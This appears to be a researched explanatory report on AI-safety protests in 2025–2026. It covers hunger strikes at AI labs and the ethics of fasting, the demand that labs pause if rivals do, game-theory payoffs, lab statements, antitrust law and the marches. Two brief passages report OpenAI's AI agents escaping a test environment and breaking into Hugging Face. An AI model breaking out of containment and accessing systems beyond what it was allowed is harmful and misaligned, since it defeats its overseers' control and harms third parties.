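Gandhi had a better answer to the charge of coercion when he threatened to fast over a Hindu temple at Guruvayur that excluded people whom other Hindus treated as untouchable. Open's *What Gandhi would tell our serial fasters* says he promised to postpone the fast if most local worshippers opposed letting them in. He said he only wanted to stir people who already agreed with him but were "sluggish".

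The London request fits this model fairly well, since Hassabis had already signed a warning about extinction. Amodei had signed it too, but Reichstadter's main demand was for Amodei to act against his own belief that careful people should build the technology. Reichstadter's request for a meeting was closer to persuasion, although if Amodei had come, it would have been partly to end the fast.

Gandhi set other conditions too, some of them in an article of April 1946 that Gandhi (1960) reprints.

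| Gandhi's condition | Reichstadter at Anthropic | Trazzi and Sheremet at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is not selfish | Met | Met |
| Every other way of getting redress has failed | Doubtful, as he began before Anthropic could answer his letter | Doubtful, as earlier protests there had asked for different things |
| The striker is not imitating someone else | Met, as far as anyone knows | Not met, as Trazzi followed Reichstadter |
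| The striker says nothing harsh in order to hurt the opponent | Doubtful | Met, by Trazzi's account |

Gandhi also thought that a person who began a fast out of conviction had to continue whether or not it could succeed. This rule is dangerous, and Trazzi was right to stop when doctors told him to.

Some philosophers accept that hunger strikes are coercive but think they can still be justified. Inquest's *A Weapon of Last Resort* argues that prisoners who threaten to starve to force a choice on the authorities may be in the right, because they often have no working way to complain and control little except their own bodies. Gandhi, by contrast, condemned the prison hunger strikes of British suffragettes and Irish republicans as a kind of blackmail.

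This defence is weaker for people outside prison. Reichstadter and Trazzi could write, march, lobby and vote, and both did some of these things. They would probably answer that other campaigners had been doing all this for two years while the companies kept building AI.

Inquest also cites research on more than 1,000 hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004, of which over 75% succeeded. This doesn't fully answer Samin, because a prison has custody of its strikers and is accountable for their deaths, while a company has no such responsibility for a stranger outside its office. A prison can often grant what strikers ask, such as an end to solitary confinement, but Anthropic could not stop developing frontier models without giving up most of its business. The 75% figure may be too high, too, because short, unsuccessful strikes are the least likely to be recorded.

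A harsher comparison is with taking hostages. The philosophy paper *Moral Coercion* uses the term for taking hostages and using human shields, in which someone exploits other people's commitment to morality for wrongful ends. A hunger striker also relies on the target's unwillingness to let a person die. But the striker directly endangers only themselves, and moral coercion requires a wrongful end. Someone who believes AI companies are putting everyone's lives at risk will not think stopping them is wrongful, while someone who expects AI to cure diseases might.

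Gandhi's advice to the target of a fast depends on the same judgement. In passages collected in *Fasting in Satyagraha*, he says that anyone who thinks the aim of a fast is unworthy should refuse to yield, even if the person fasting dies. If Amodei honestly believed that Anthropic's work made the world safer, he could refuse to stop it on those grounds, but that belief would have been a weak reason to refuse a conversation.

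### Risking one's own life

One participant in the debate with Samin said he was willing to die to reduce the risk of human extinction by even a small percentage, and called the maths "trivial". He thought the moral rules against gambling with lives applied mostly to other people's lives. He pointed out that medical ethics treats researchers who experiment on themselves differently from those who experiment on others.

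A hunger strike has an advantage over violence because the striker bears most of the harm. Barry Horne's 1998 hunger strike lost much of that advantage once militants threatened to kill researchers if he died. A striker's family and friends also suffer, though, and the employees who walk past every morning may too.

Another participant replied that people had sacrificed themselves uselessly for causes so often that nobody should trust their own calculation. He worried that suicidal people would use a tiny chance of saving the world as a reason to die instead of getting help. Samin accepted that a life could be worth giving, but thought that most people who believed they faced this choice were wrong, and that their friends should assume so.

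Samin's view seems the most sensible. The maths is trivial only if the death would reduce the risk, and nobody in the discussion gave a good reason to think it would. Someone who had spoken to Trazzi before he started pointed out that Google DeepMind could ignore him if he was not willing to die, and that if he did die, the world would lose a useful person and the company should still ignore him.

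Trazzi hoped his example would bring in other people, and it did bring in Sheremet. But a critic replied that if the newcomers were not willing to die either, the company could ignore them too, and if they were, Trazzi would have drawn them into more danger than he was prepared to face himself.

### Medical danger and consent

Every form of hunger strike can do serious and lasting harm, according to *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a public hunger strike by asylum seekers in Germany. Hunger strikes can cause kidney failure, inflammation of the bowel and a brain disorder that damages memory. Starvation can also cause confusion, delusions and psychosis, so strikers may lose the ability to judge whether to continue. Starting to eat again can be fatal without medical care, because it can upset the body's chemistry.

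Irreversible damage begins when the body starts breaking down muscle and organs, which Inquest says can happen after as little as three days. Trazzi fainted within a week. Some supporters thought the strikers were in little danger because they were young and taking supplements, but Samin replied that any hunger strike will eventually kill a person, whatever supplements they take.

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Malta on Hunger Strikers* (1991, last revised in 2017) asks doctors to make sure that strikers are mentally able to decide, that they understand what may happen to them, and that nobody is pressuring them. It also says doctors should talk to strikers in private, ask them every day whether they want to continue, and record what treatment each would accept after losing the ability to communicate.

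The World Medical Association calls force-feeding a mentally competent person "never ethically acceptable". It says doctors may not put undue pressure on strikers to stop, or make their care depend on stopping. A doctor may let a determined striker die, but in rare cases may override an earlier refusal of treatment, for example if the striker seems to have refused under duress. A doctor who cannot accept a striker's refusal must refer the striker to one who can.

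These rules protect a person's right to refuse food, and a doctor can respect that right even if they think the strike is a terrible idea. The association wrote them mainly for prisons and detention centres. *Ethical challenges in health care during collective hunger strikes* (Haselwarter, 2024) points out that ethicists have hardly discussed strikes in public places.

No doctor is in charge of a hunger strike on a pavement, so the striker has to find one. Strikers often have an audience, however, and someone who posts the day count to followers every morning may find it embarrassing to stop. The declaration's warning about peer pressure seems to apply to followers as much as to fellow prisoners. The doctors who advised Trazzi to stop did not violate the declaration, since an honest warning is not undue pressure.

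### Imitation, friends and moderators

One commenter on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, a discussion of Reichstadter's fast on the main effective altruism forum, said the fast looked more like "delusional self-harm" than legitimate protest. The commenter thought it could not force Anthropic to do anything and would get attention mostly from people who already agreed. That attention might encourage others to harm themselves to get the same response. The commenter reported the post to the forum's moderators and wanted them to make it less visible.

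Nothing suggests that any of the 2025 strikers was delusional, and they gave clear reasons for what they did. The fear that others would copy them was more reasonable. Trazzi had followed Reichstadter's example, and when Remmelt reposted Trazzi's statement, he added that this "may become a trend".

Gandhi faced the same complaint in 1946, when a correspondent told him that fasting had become an epidemic, with people fasting for pay rises and to be selected as election candidates, and that he was to blame. Gandhi agreed that the argument had force. He wrote that there was "no room for imitation in fasts" and that ridiculous ones "spread like plague", but he would not give up fasting himself.

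More extreme protests have spread too. The sociologist Michael Biggs identified more than 500 protest suicides in the four decades after a Buddhist monk killed himself in Saigon in 1963, and most or all seem to have drawn on the monk's example. A hunger strike with a planned end is far less dangerous, but a movement that tells young people the world may end soon should expect some listeners to be in distress already.

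*Hunger Strike*, a bioethics article, argues that political movements should dissuade their supporters from hunger striking because it does harm however it ends. Gandhi seems harsher, writing that if a man fasts for an improper cause, his friends have a duty to let him die rather than let the cause win. This rules out giving in, but his friends could still try to talk him out of the fast. Samin noted that strikers often survive because their supporters publicly beg them to stop, which gives them an honourable way out. Friends of someone striking against an AI company can do this without asking the company for anything.

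The case for hiding posts about a fast is weaker. Newspapers were covering Reichstadter anyway, and hiding the discussions would also have hidden the arguments against copying him. Another participant wanted critics to hold back, out of solidarity and because the strikers might read what they wrote. Samin answered that if a community is afraid to criticise a sacrifice, more people will make needless ones. He asked others to tell him and everyone else if he ever did something stupid.

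### Sincerity and desperation

A fast is a serious hardship, so it is good evidence that the striker means what he says. This matters because some people suspect that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to make it sound powerful. A chief executive might sign a warning for that reason, since signing takes little effort, but nobody would go without food for 30 days to market a company's product.

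But sincere people can be wrong. Samin also wanted the public to hear that scientists think AI might kill everyone, and why, and he doubted that the strikes would teach them this. Someone who walked past the chalkboard might learn only that one man was very frightened. A commenter suggested that the chief executives' silence would at least make them look unfeeling. Perhaps it would, but that wouldn't show they were wrong about AI.

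Samin also thought the strikers had acted out of powerlessness. Trazzi said he did not feel powerless and found it empowering to say honestly what he thought Google DeepMind should do. Anyone watching would find it hard to tell conviction from desperation, and a striker may well feel both.

Others thought the critics were overconfident. One commenter in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic* had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work. The commenter did not know whether this applied to hunger strikes, but saw no strong evidence that hunger strikes were useless. Seven readers marked their agreement and none disagreed, so opinion on the forum may have been less hostile than the angriest comments suggested.

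### Opinion by the end of 2026

Elliot Callender's fast outside Anthropic in November 2026 addressed some of Samin's objections, though he may not have read them. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and promised to end the fast if any one was met. One was a warning from Anthropic that "AI might kill everyone", which asks much less of a company than stopping its work. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wanted Anthropic to put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. That is close to what Samin would have asked of Hassabis, but no company would agree to spend that much on it.

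Callender was also more open about using pressure. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for more than 40 days. If Anthropic gave in to avoid bad press, it would be yielding to coercion in the Metta Center's sense, however good the cause.

Several people skipped their Thanksgiving meal in solidarity with him, giving him some of the support Samin had looked for. But on 2 December Pho still found a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates think the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. There is too little evidence to tell whether the critics of 2025 had changed their minds.

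## The demand that each lab promise to pause if the others do

Michaël Trazzi ended his hunger strike in September 2025 without the promise he wanted from Demis Hassabis. In 2026 his group, Stop the AI Race, took much the same request to the heads of all the major AI companies and held marches in San Francisco to back it. The group says the chief executive of every major lab "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

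Sloan quotes this wording and explains that a protest movement with an objective someone could conceivably meet was appealing, whereas a march against AI in general would not have been.

A chief executive could make this promise and keep training models, because it requires nothing as long as one major rival continues. The usual reason companies give for not stopping, that a less careful rival would take the lead, is therefore no reason to refuse. An executive who refuses seems to be saying that he would keep going even if everyone else stopped.

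Stop The AI Race worded the demand slightly differently in its invitation to the March 2026 march, where it called this "a pause in principle". In that version, a company would pause if every other lab in the world stopped, not just every major one. A company could use that condition to put off pausing forever, since some small lab will always be training something. Neither version specifies what would start the pause, how long it would last or who could end it.

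### Two labs and two sets of payoffs

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when such a promise would work. Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers for each outcome are invented, and a higher number is better for the lab that gets it.

| Racing alone is best | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
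| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Here A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to the real companies.

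The second table swaps the two best results, so that a lab gets 4 from a joint pause and only 3 from racing alone.

| A joint pause is best | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is an assurance game. Each lab wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so each only needs enough confidence that the other will pause. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Pausing is harder to justify with more labs. If one lab racing would defeat the pause and A has five independent rivals, each rival has to be about 87% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all five do.

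In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone changes nothing. Once B has paused, A gets 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word, and B knows this. Inspections can make cheating less attractive. Suppose a lab that cheats gets 4 if it gets away with it, but only 1 if it is caught, because the other lab starts racing again. Cheating is then not worthwhile if inspectors catch it more than a third of the time. But if a lab thinks winning the race alone is worth 10, inspectors have to catch cheating more than seven-ninths of the time.

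A promise is more useful in the assurance game, because a lab that expects the others to stop has no reason to break it. But it is weaker evidence that a lab intends to pause than it seems. A lab that planned to race might make the same promise to get its rival to pause, since that would raise its own payoff from 1 to 3.

Which table is closer to the truth depends mostly on what executives believe about the danger. If a superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, winning the race would not benefit the winner. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Someone with that view should find the second table plausible. But Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may think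 it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In that case, the first table applies even if executives are sincerely afraid.

### Checking that the others have stopped

"Credibly" is therefore the most important word in the demand. Inspectors would have to look inside companies that guard their methods closely, which is difficult even when a company is willing. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence, saying that the evidence might help other developers. A rival deciding whether to pause would have had to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

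Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last would probably be the most useful for checking whether a lab has paused, since a large training run needs many chips for weeks or months.

Chinese labs are the hardest part. If two American labs pause and a Chinese one races, both American labs get the 0 that comes from pausing alone. Stop the AI Race's wording prevents this by having the promise take effect only once the Chinese lab stops too, but it also gives every lab in the world a veto. Leaving the Chinese companies out would not work for long. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than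 six to twelve months ahead of China. Amodei has written that slowing down would greatly reduce the risk if it bought "even an extra year or two", which is longer than that lead.

### What the labs have said

Lab leaders have said many things that sound like the promise the protesters demand. In the table, a wish is something a person would like to happen, an expectation is a prediction of what a company would do, and a commitment is a statement of what the company will do.

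| Date | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter, on helping a rival that is close to AGI | Commitment |
| 2023 | Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Commitment, removed in February 2026 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis, on whether he would advocate a joint pause | Wish |
| June 2026 | Anthropic, on joining a verified pause | Expectation |
| July 2026 | Hassabis's essay on oversight | Wish |
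| July 2026 | Staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier" | Wish |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay on slowing down | Commitment to let in evaluators, and otherwise a wish |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | Temporary steps at Anthropic, and a wish for new laws |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's proposal for shared limits | Wish |
| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic's reply on how to measure those limits | Wish |

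Under its charter, OpenAI would typically start helping the other project once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have stopped competing, but the leader would have carried on with OpenAI's help, which is nearly the opposite of a pause. OpenAI could also decide for itself whether a rival cared enough about safety to qualify.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter than anything the marchers ask for. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if it lacked the safeguards they required, whatever its rivals did. It dropped the promise in February 2026, about a month before Stop the AI Race marched from its offices. In both payoff tables, a lab that stops alone gets 0. Anthropic made a similar argument that June, and Felstead quotes its view that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without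 giving the world the wider debate it needs.

OpenAI has also made a pledge of this older kind. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), it has promised that if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, the company will pause development until it can build better controls. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several outside experts thought this might have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm that it had.

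Hassabis gave the first answer that pleased the protesters. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, to let regulation and society catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing. "I think so," he said, and described his dream of an international laboratory, like the physics centre CERN, for the last steps to AGI. He added that a pause would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called this a pretty easy thing to say, because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Stop the AI Race told its supporters that Hassabis had "taken the first step". That overstated his answer, because he had not promised that Google DeepMind would join a pause.

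According to Stop the AI Race, Amodei said at the same event that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible.

Anthropic came closest to the demand that June, in an essay on recursive self-improvement. The company wrote that if the world had systems for verifying a pause, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Sloan thought the essay kept the spirit of the marchers' demand despite a few extra clauses. Those clauses matter a lot, because nobody has built the verification systems and a company that expects to pause may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic was more careful than the protesters in other ways, writing that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

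In July Hassabis published an essay proposing a more official plan. According to Semafor's summary, the United States would set up a standards body, companies would show it new models 30 days before launch, and the labs could coordinate a "slowdown" if the body found major risks. Hassabis did not say his company would slow down before such a body existed.

### From pausing to pacing

On 28 July employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives 1,224 signatures, and includes a count of how many came from each of the three labs:

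| Company | Signers | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. Sam Altman told reporters he had discussed "the need to pace it" with the White House, according to Axios.

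The signers disagreed about how far to go. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who also signed did not favour stopping. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The vague wording let both camps sign. Mowshowitz thought this was a good compromise, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the signers had played down the danger.

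Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs must slow down because AI was now speeding up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and speed limits, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was not offering what the marchers wanted. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours.

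Amodei (2026) addressed a pause more directly on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. "Infeasible" fits what the company had said in June, since there was still no way to verify a pause. "Undesirable" is much harder to reconcile with the June statement, in which Anthropic had said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause and had expected to join one.

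Anthropic also took two steps alongside the essay. Parekh reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will also not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Neither depends on what rivals do, so for a few weeks Anthropic was doing, on a small scale, what no lab should do alone according to the payoff tables.

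Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every lab should be willing to make the same commitment. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without those details, the proposal does not yet hold OpenAI to any specific limit.

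They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate". He also warned that the score does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so a lab could stay under the limit and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan offered to work on the measure but did not commit Anthropic to stop at any particular score.

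By early December, then, none of the three chief executives had made the promise in the form that Stop the AI Race requested.

### Whether companies can do this without governments

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed the idea in September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the economist Christian Catalini made the same point about the July statement.

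This is a good argument against pausing alone, but a weak one against the conditional promise, because the promise would let American labs continue for as long as Chinese labs did. It does show that the promise might never take effect, a point Mikhail Samin made to Trazzi during the hunger strike. Supporters can answer that a government is more likely to negotiate if its own companies have said they would accept the result. That seems plausible, although a company could help just as much by publicly asking for a treaty.

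OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever once wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. A temporary pause by a few companies with enormous data centres would need much less surveillance than a permanent worldwide ban, but it would still need inspectors in at least two rival countries.

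Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a blunter objection to the July statement: "It is their company. They could just stop." He is right that nobody forces them to build the next model. The payoff tables show why a frightened executive might continue anyway, but they don't justify it.

### Whether antitrust law forbids it

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually break American antitrust law. Felstead explains that courts treat such agreements as illegal "per se", without considering the reasons for them, and might treat a joint pause the same way. Safety may not be a sufficient defense. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

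The legal risk also depends on how the labs arrange a pause. Felstead discusses *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work if its model fails a safety test, and the others, once notified, pause similar work until they have dealt with the danger. The risk is small if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, moderate if each lab makes a deal with a shared auditor, and large if the labs sign a contract with each other. Measures that would make a pause hold, such as inspections and penalties, would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

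Stop the AI Race's version probably belongs in the middle too. Each chief executive would make a separate statement, but the statements would refer to one another, and a court might read them together as a deal.

Felstead thinks the cleanest answer is a law that requires developers to stop at a given level of danger, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposals include such a law, with thresholds that would block the training of models without adequate safeguards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Antitrust law does not stop an executive from saying he would support a legally required pause.

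### Whether a cheap promise buys goodwill for nothing

The promise appeals to executives but proves little, because a company could make it, be praised for it and never have to act. Trent thinks that talk of slowing the frontier protects the leading companies from competition. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei was very concerned about the risks, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. Karpf also objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators with bank supervisors, because the supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

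The best reply is that campaigners can use a public promise later, as PauseAI did with Google's Seoul commitments. An executive who has made the conditional promise would find it awkward to oppose the inspections that could bring it into effect. But Anthropic's change of policy in February shows that a company can withdraw a promise that has become inconvenient.

A company's support for independent audits might be a better test than the promise itself, because any verified pause would need them. OpenAI does poorly on this test. In September Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. However, Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and evaluating its strongest models that month, after an agent got out of its test environment. The company says the halt came "at a real competitive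 cost".

Employees could also make the promise without waiting for their chief executives. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal on LessWrong, describes a website where researchers would pledge to stop ordinary work if enough people at the other labs did too. They might take leave, walk out or agree to work only on safety. The site would show how many had pledged at each company without naming the companies. If the pledge took effect, employees would risk much more than chief executives would under theirs, because they could lose their jobs.

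## The marches of February to October 2026

In 2026 the protests at the labs drew hundreds of people for the first time, up from dozens. Campaigners marched past the companies' offices on three Saturdays, once in London and twice in San Francisco. In the autumn they held smaller weekday rallies and turned their attention from chief executives to politicians.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Whom they asked to act | Turnout |
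|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London: OpenAI, Meta and Google | Chief executives and the British government | About 300 on the march |
| 21 March | San Francisco: Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Chief executives | "Dozens" to nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Chief executives | Probably 200 to 300 |
| 17 September | San Francisco: planned for OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | The mayor and the Board of Supervisors | About two dozen |
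| 20 October | OpenAI in San Francisco, and other cities and campuses | Congress | About two dozen at OpenAI |

### London, 28 February

PauseAI UK organised the London march with Pull the Plug, a group that campaigns against the harm AI products already do. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, had set up Pull the Plug a few months earlier. They want citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how companies develop AI.

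The marchers set off from OpenAI's London office and walked around King's Cross to the offices of Meta and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. They wanted the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, as they believed Demis Hassabis had done at Davos. They also criticised the British government, which PauseAI said had promised to prioritise AI safety but had not even held a consultation on a new law. Afterwards people discussed their worries about AI in small groups.

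PauseAI said that day that more than 300 people had marched. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. These figures are compatible if people came and went, though most of them come from the organisers. Transformer reported that PauseAI's mock trial of Google DeepMind the previous June had drawn only a few dozen people.

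Joseph Miller estimates that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests has doubled about every seven months. In *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), he imagines a million people marching through Westminster one day. At that rate, attendance would take nearly seven years to grow from 300 to a million. Miller thinks it might happen sooner if a serious AI accident frightened the public.

### San Francisco, 21 March

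Three weeks later, Stop the AI Race held its first San Francisco march, starting at Anthropic. When Michaël Trazzi announced it, he pointed out that the company had just dropped its promise to pause. The speakers and groups he listed included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley professor Will Fithian, PauseAI, and QuitGPT, which had rallied against OpenAI's Pentagon deal earlier that month. Guido Reichstadter returned to the building where he had fasted for 30 days.

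Accounts of the turnout differ severalfold. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, written for a local television station, Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" outside Anthropic. Futurism put the crowd there at nearly 200. Two days before the march, Trazzi (2026) wrote in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that he expected about 140 people. One marcher's essay, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, mentions about fifty marchers who went on to Dolores Park and "another hundred or so others", which seems to mean about 150 in all.

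The most likely figure is therefore between 150 and 200. Campbell may have arrived before most of the crowd, and "dozens" could describe 150 people anyway. Trazzi claimed the protest was the biggest on AI safety in American history, though it was smaller than the one in London. The claim is plausible, since earlier American protests had drawn dozens at most.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes AI-generated coverage of the march with a picture of a dense crowd and a pink-haired woman in front of a banner that read "SAVE OUR JOBS". The organisers actually demanded a conditional pause, and Trazzi had talked to Campbell about self-improving AI and extinction.

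### San Francisco, 11 July

For the July march, Trazzi brought together 13 groups and called the event The AI Protest. Anthropic had written in June that it would "expect" to join a verified pause, and Trazzi wanted chief executives to turn expectations like this into commitments. His announcement said a company would have to stop only if China did too.

The marchers met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street drawbridge and passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game on their way to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had a police escort and could walk in the middle of the road. Hunter photographed a large blue banner that read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE" (*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, 2026).

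Trazzi's figure of about 200 was again a forecast, made four days before the July march. Hunter, who was there, wrote "hundreds", and Sloan, who marched, put the crowd "in the low hundreds". Both descriptions fit a crowd of 200 to 300, so the July march was probably somewhat bigger than the one in March and about the same size as the London march.

### What the marchers agreed on

Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd in London, "We do not agree on everything." Transformer's reporter met a musician who wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI, and three picture-book authors and illustrators who were angry that companies were copying their work. One of the three had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. Outside Meta, the crowd shouted "no" when a speaker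 asked whether they trusted technology companies with their jobs, data and children.

People who feared human extinction also came. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but worried about Nick Bostrom's scenario in which an AI turns people into paperclips. According to Miller, PauseAI and Pull the Plug each brought about half of the marchers. The split was similar in San Francisco. Trazzi quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who jokingly described the July marchers as "half from our conspiracy and half from random anti-data-center-type groups".

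Fournes thought they had all concluded that AI development should slow down. But a pause would help some of them much more than others. If companies stopped training bigger models, they would need fewer new data centres, which would help the people worried about water. The illustrators would gain less, because existing image generators would keep running and nobody would remove their drawings from the training data.

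The marchers also disagreed about how powerful AI is. Several people in London told Transformer that people mostly used it for frivolous things such as memes, and doubted it would ever be worthwhile. Someone who fears superintelligence has to believe almost the opposite, that AI will soon do nearly everything better than people can. The two groups can march together, but they would probably want different laws. Rachael Kent, one of the London speakers, hardly mentioned AI. She had won a class action against Apple over its app store prices and talked about the power of big companies.

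Sloan belonged to neither camp. He had been grappling with language models for ten years and did not want to outlaw them. He thought businesses and researchers could spend decades working out what to do with the existing ones, a point he credited to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Sloan would support a pause even if the danger were less than extinction, because he wanted people to show that they can make choices about a powerful technology. He came to the march because its demand was precise. He guessed that most of the fans inside the stadium agreed more with the marchers than with the companies.

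*You should come to the AI protest*, a LessWrong post about the July march, addressed AI safety people who needed more persuading. It warned that they would meet people who never use AI and might hear others shout "Quit Your Job" or swear at OpenAI, but argued that this was worth putting up with because "if you stay home to avoid the noise, the noise is all that's left." The post also invited lab employees. One commenter was happy to march for the conditional pause but did not share the values of many of the groups involved.

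A single written demand made this kind of distinction easier in July than at PauseAI's Pentagon protest in 2024. Everyone could read beforehand what they would be supporting, even if they had other reasons for being there.

PauseAI UK works with groups that focus on current harms but keeps its own message on human-level and superhuman AI. Miller regards fears about jobs and autonomous weapons as important in themselves and as "a good stepping stone" to thinking about extinction. He also likes having the main demand in the group's name because that makes the demand harder to water down.

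Campaigners often look to the climate movement as a model. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with uniting many different groups, partly by linking immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term risks. Burning less petrol reduces both pollution and warming, so people worried about either want the same thing. Data centres are the nearest equivalent in AI, since building fewer of them would both save water and slow the training of new models. The comparison is weaker for copied artwork and harm to children, which have much less to do with how quickly the most advanced models improve.

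### An "AI emergency" in San Francisco, 17 September

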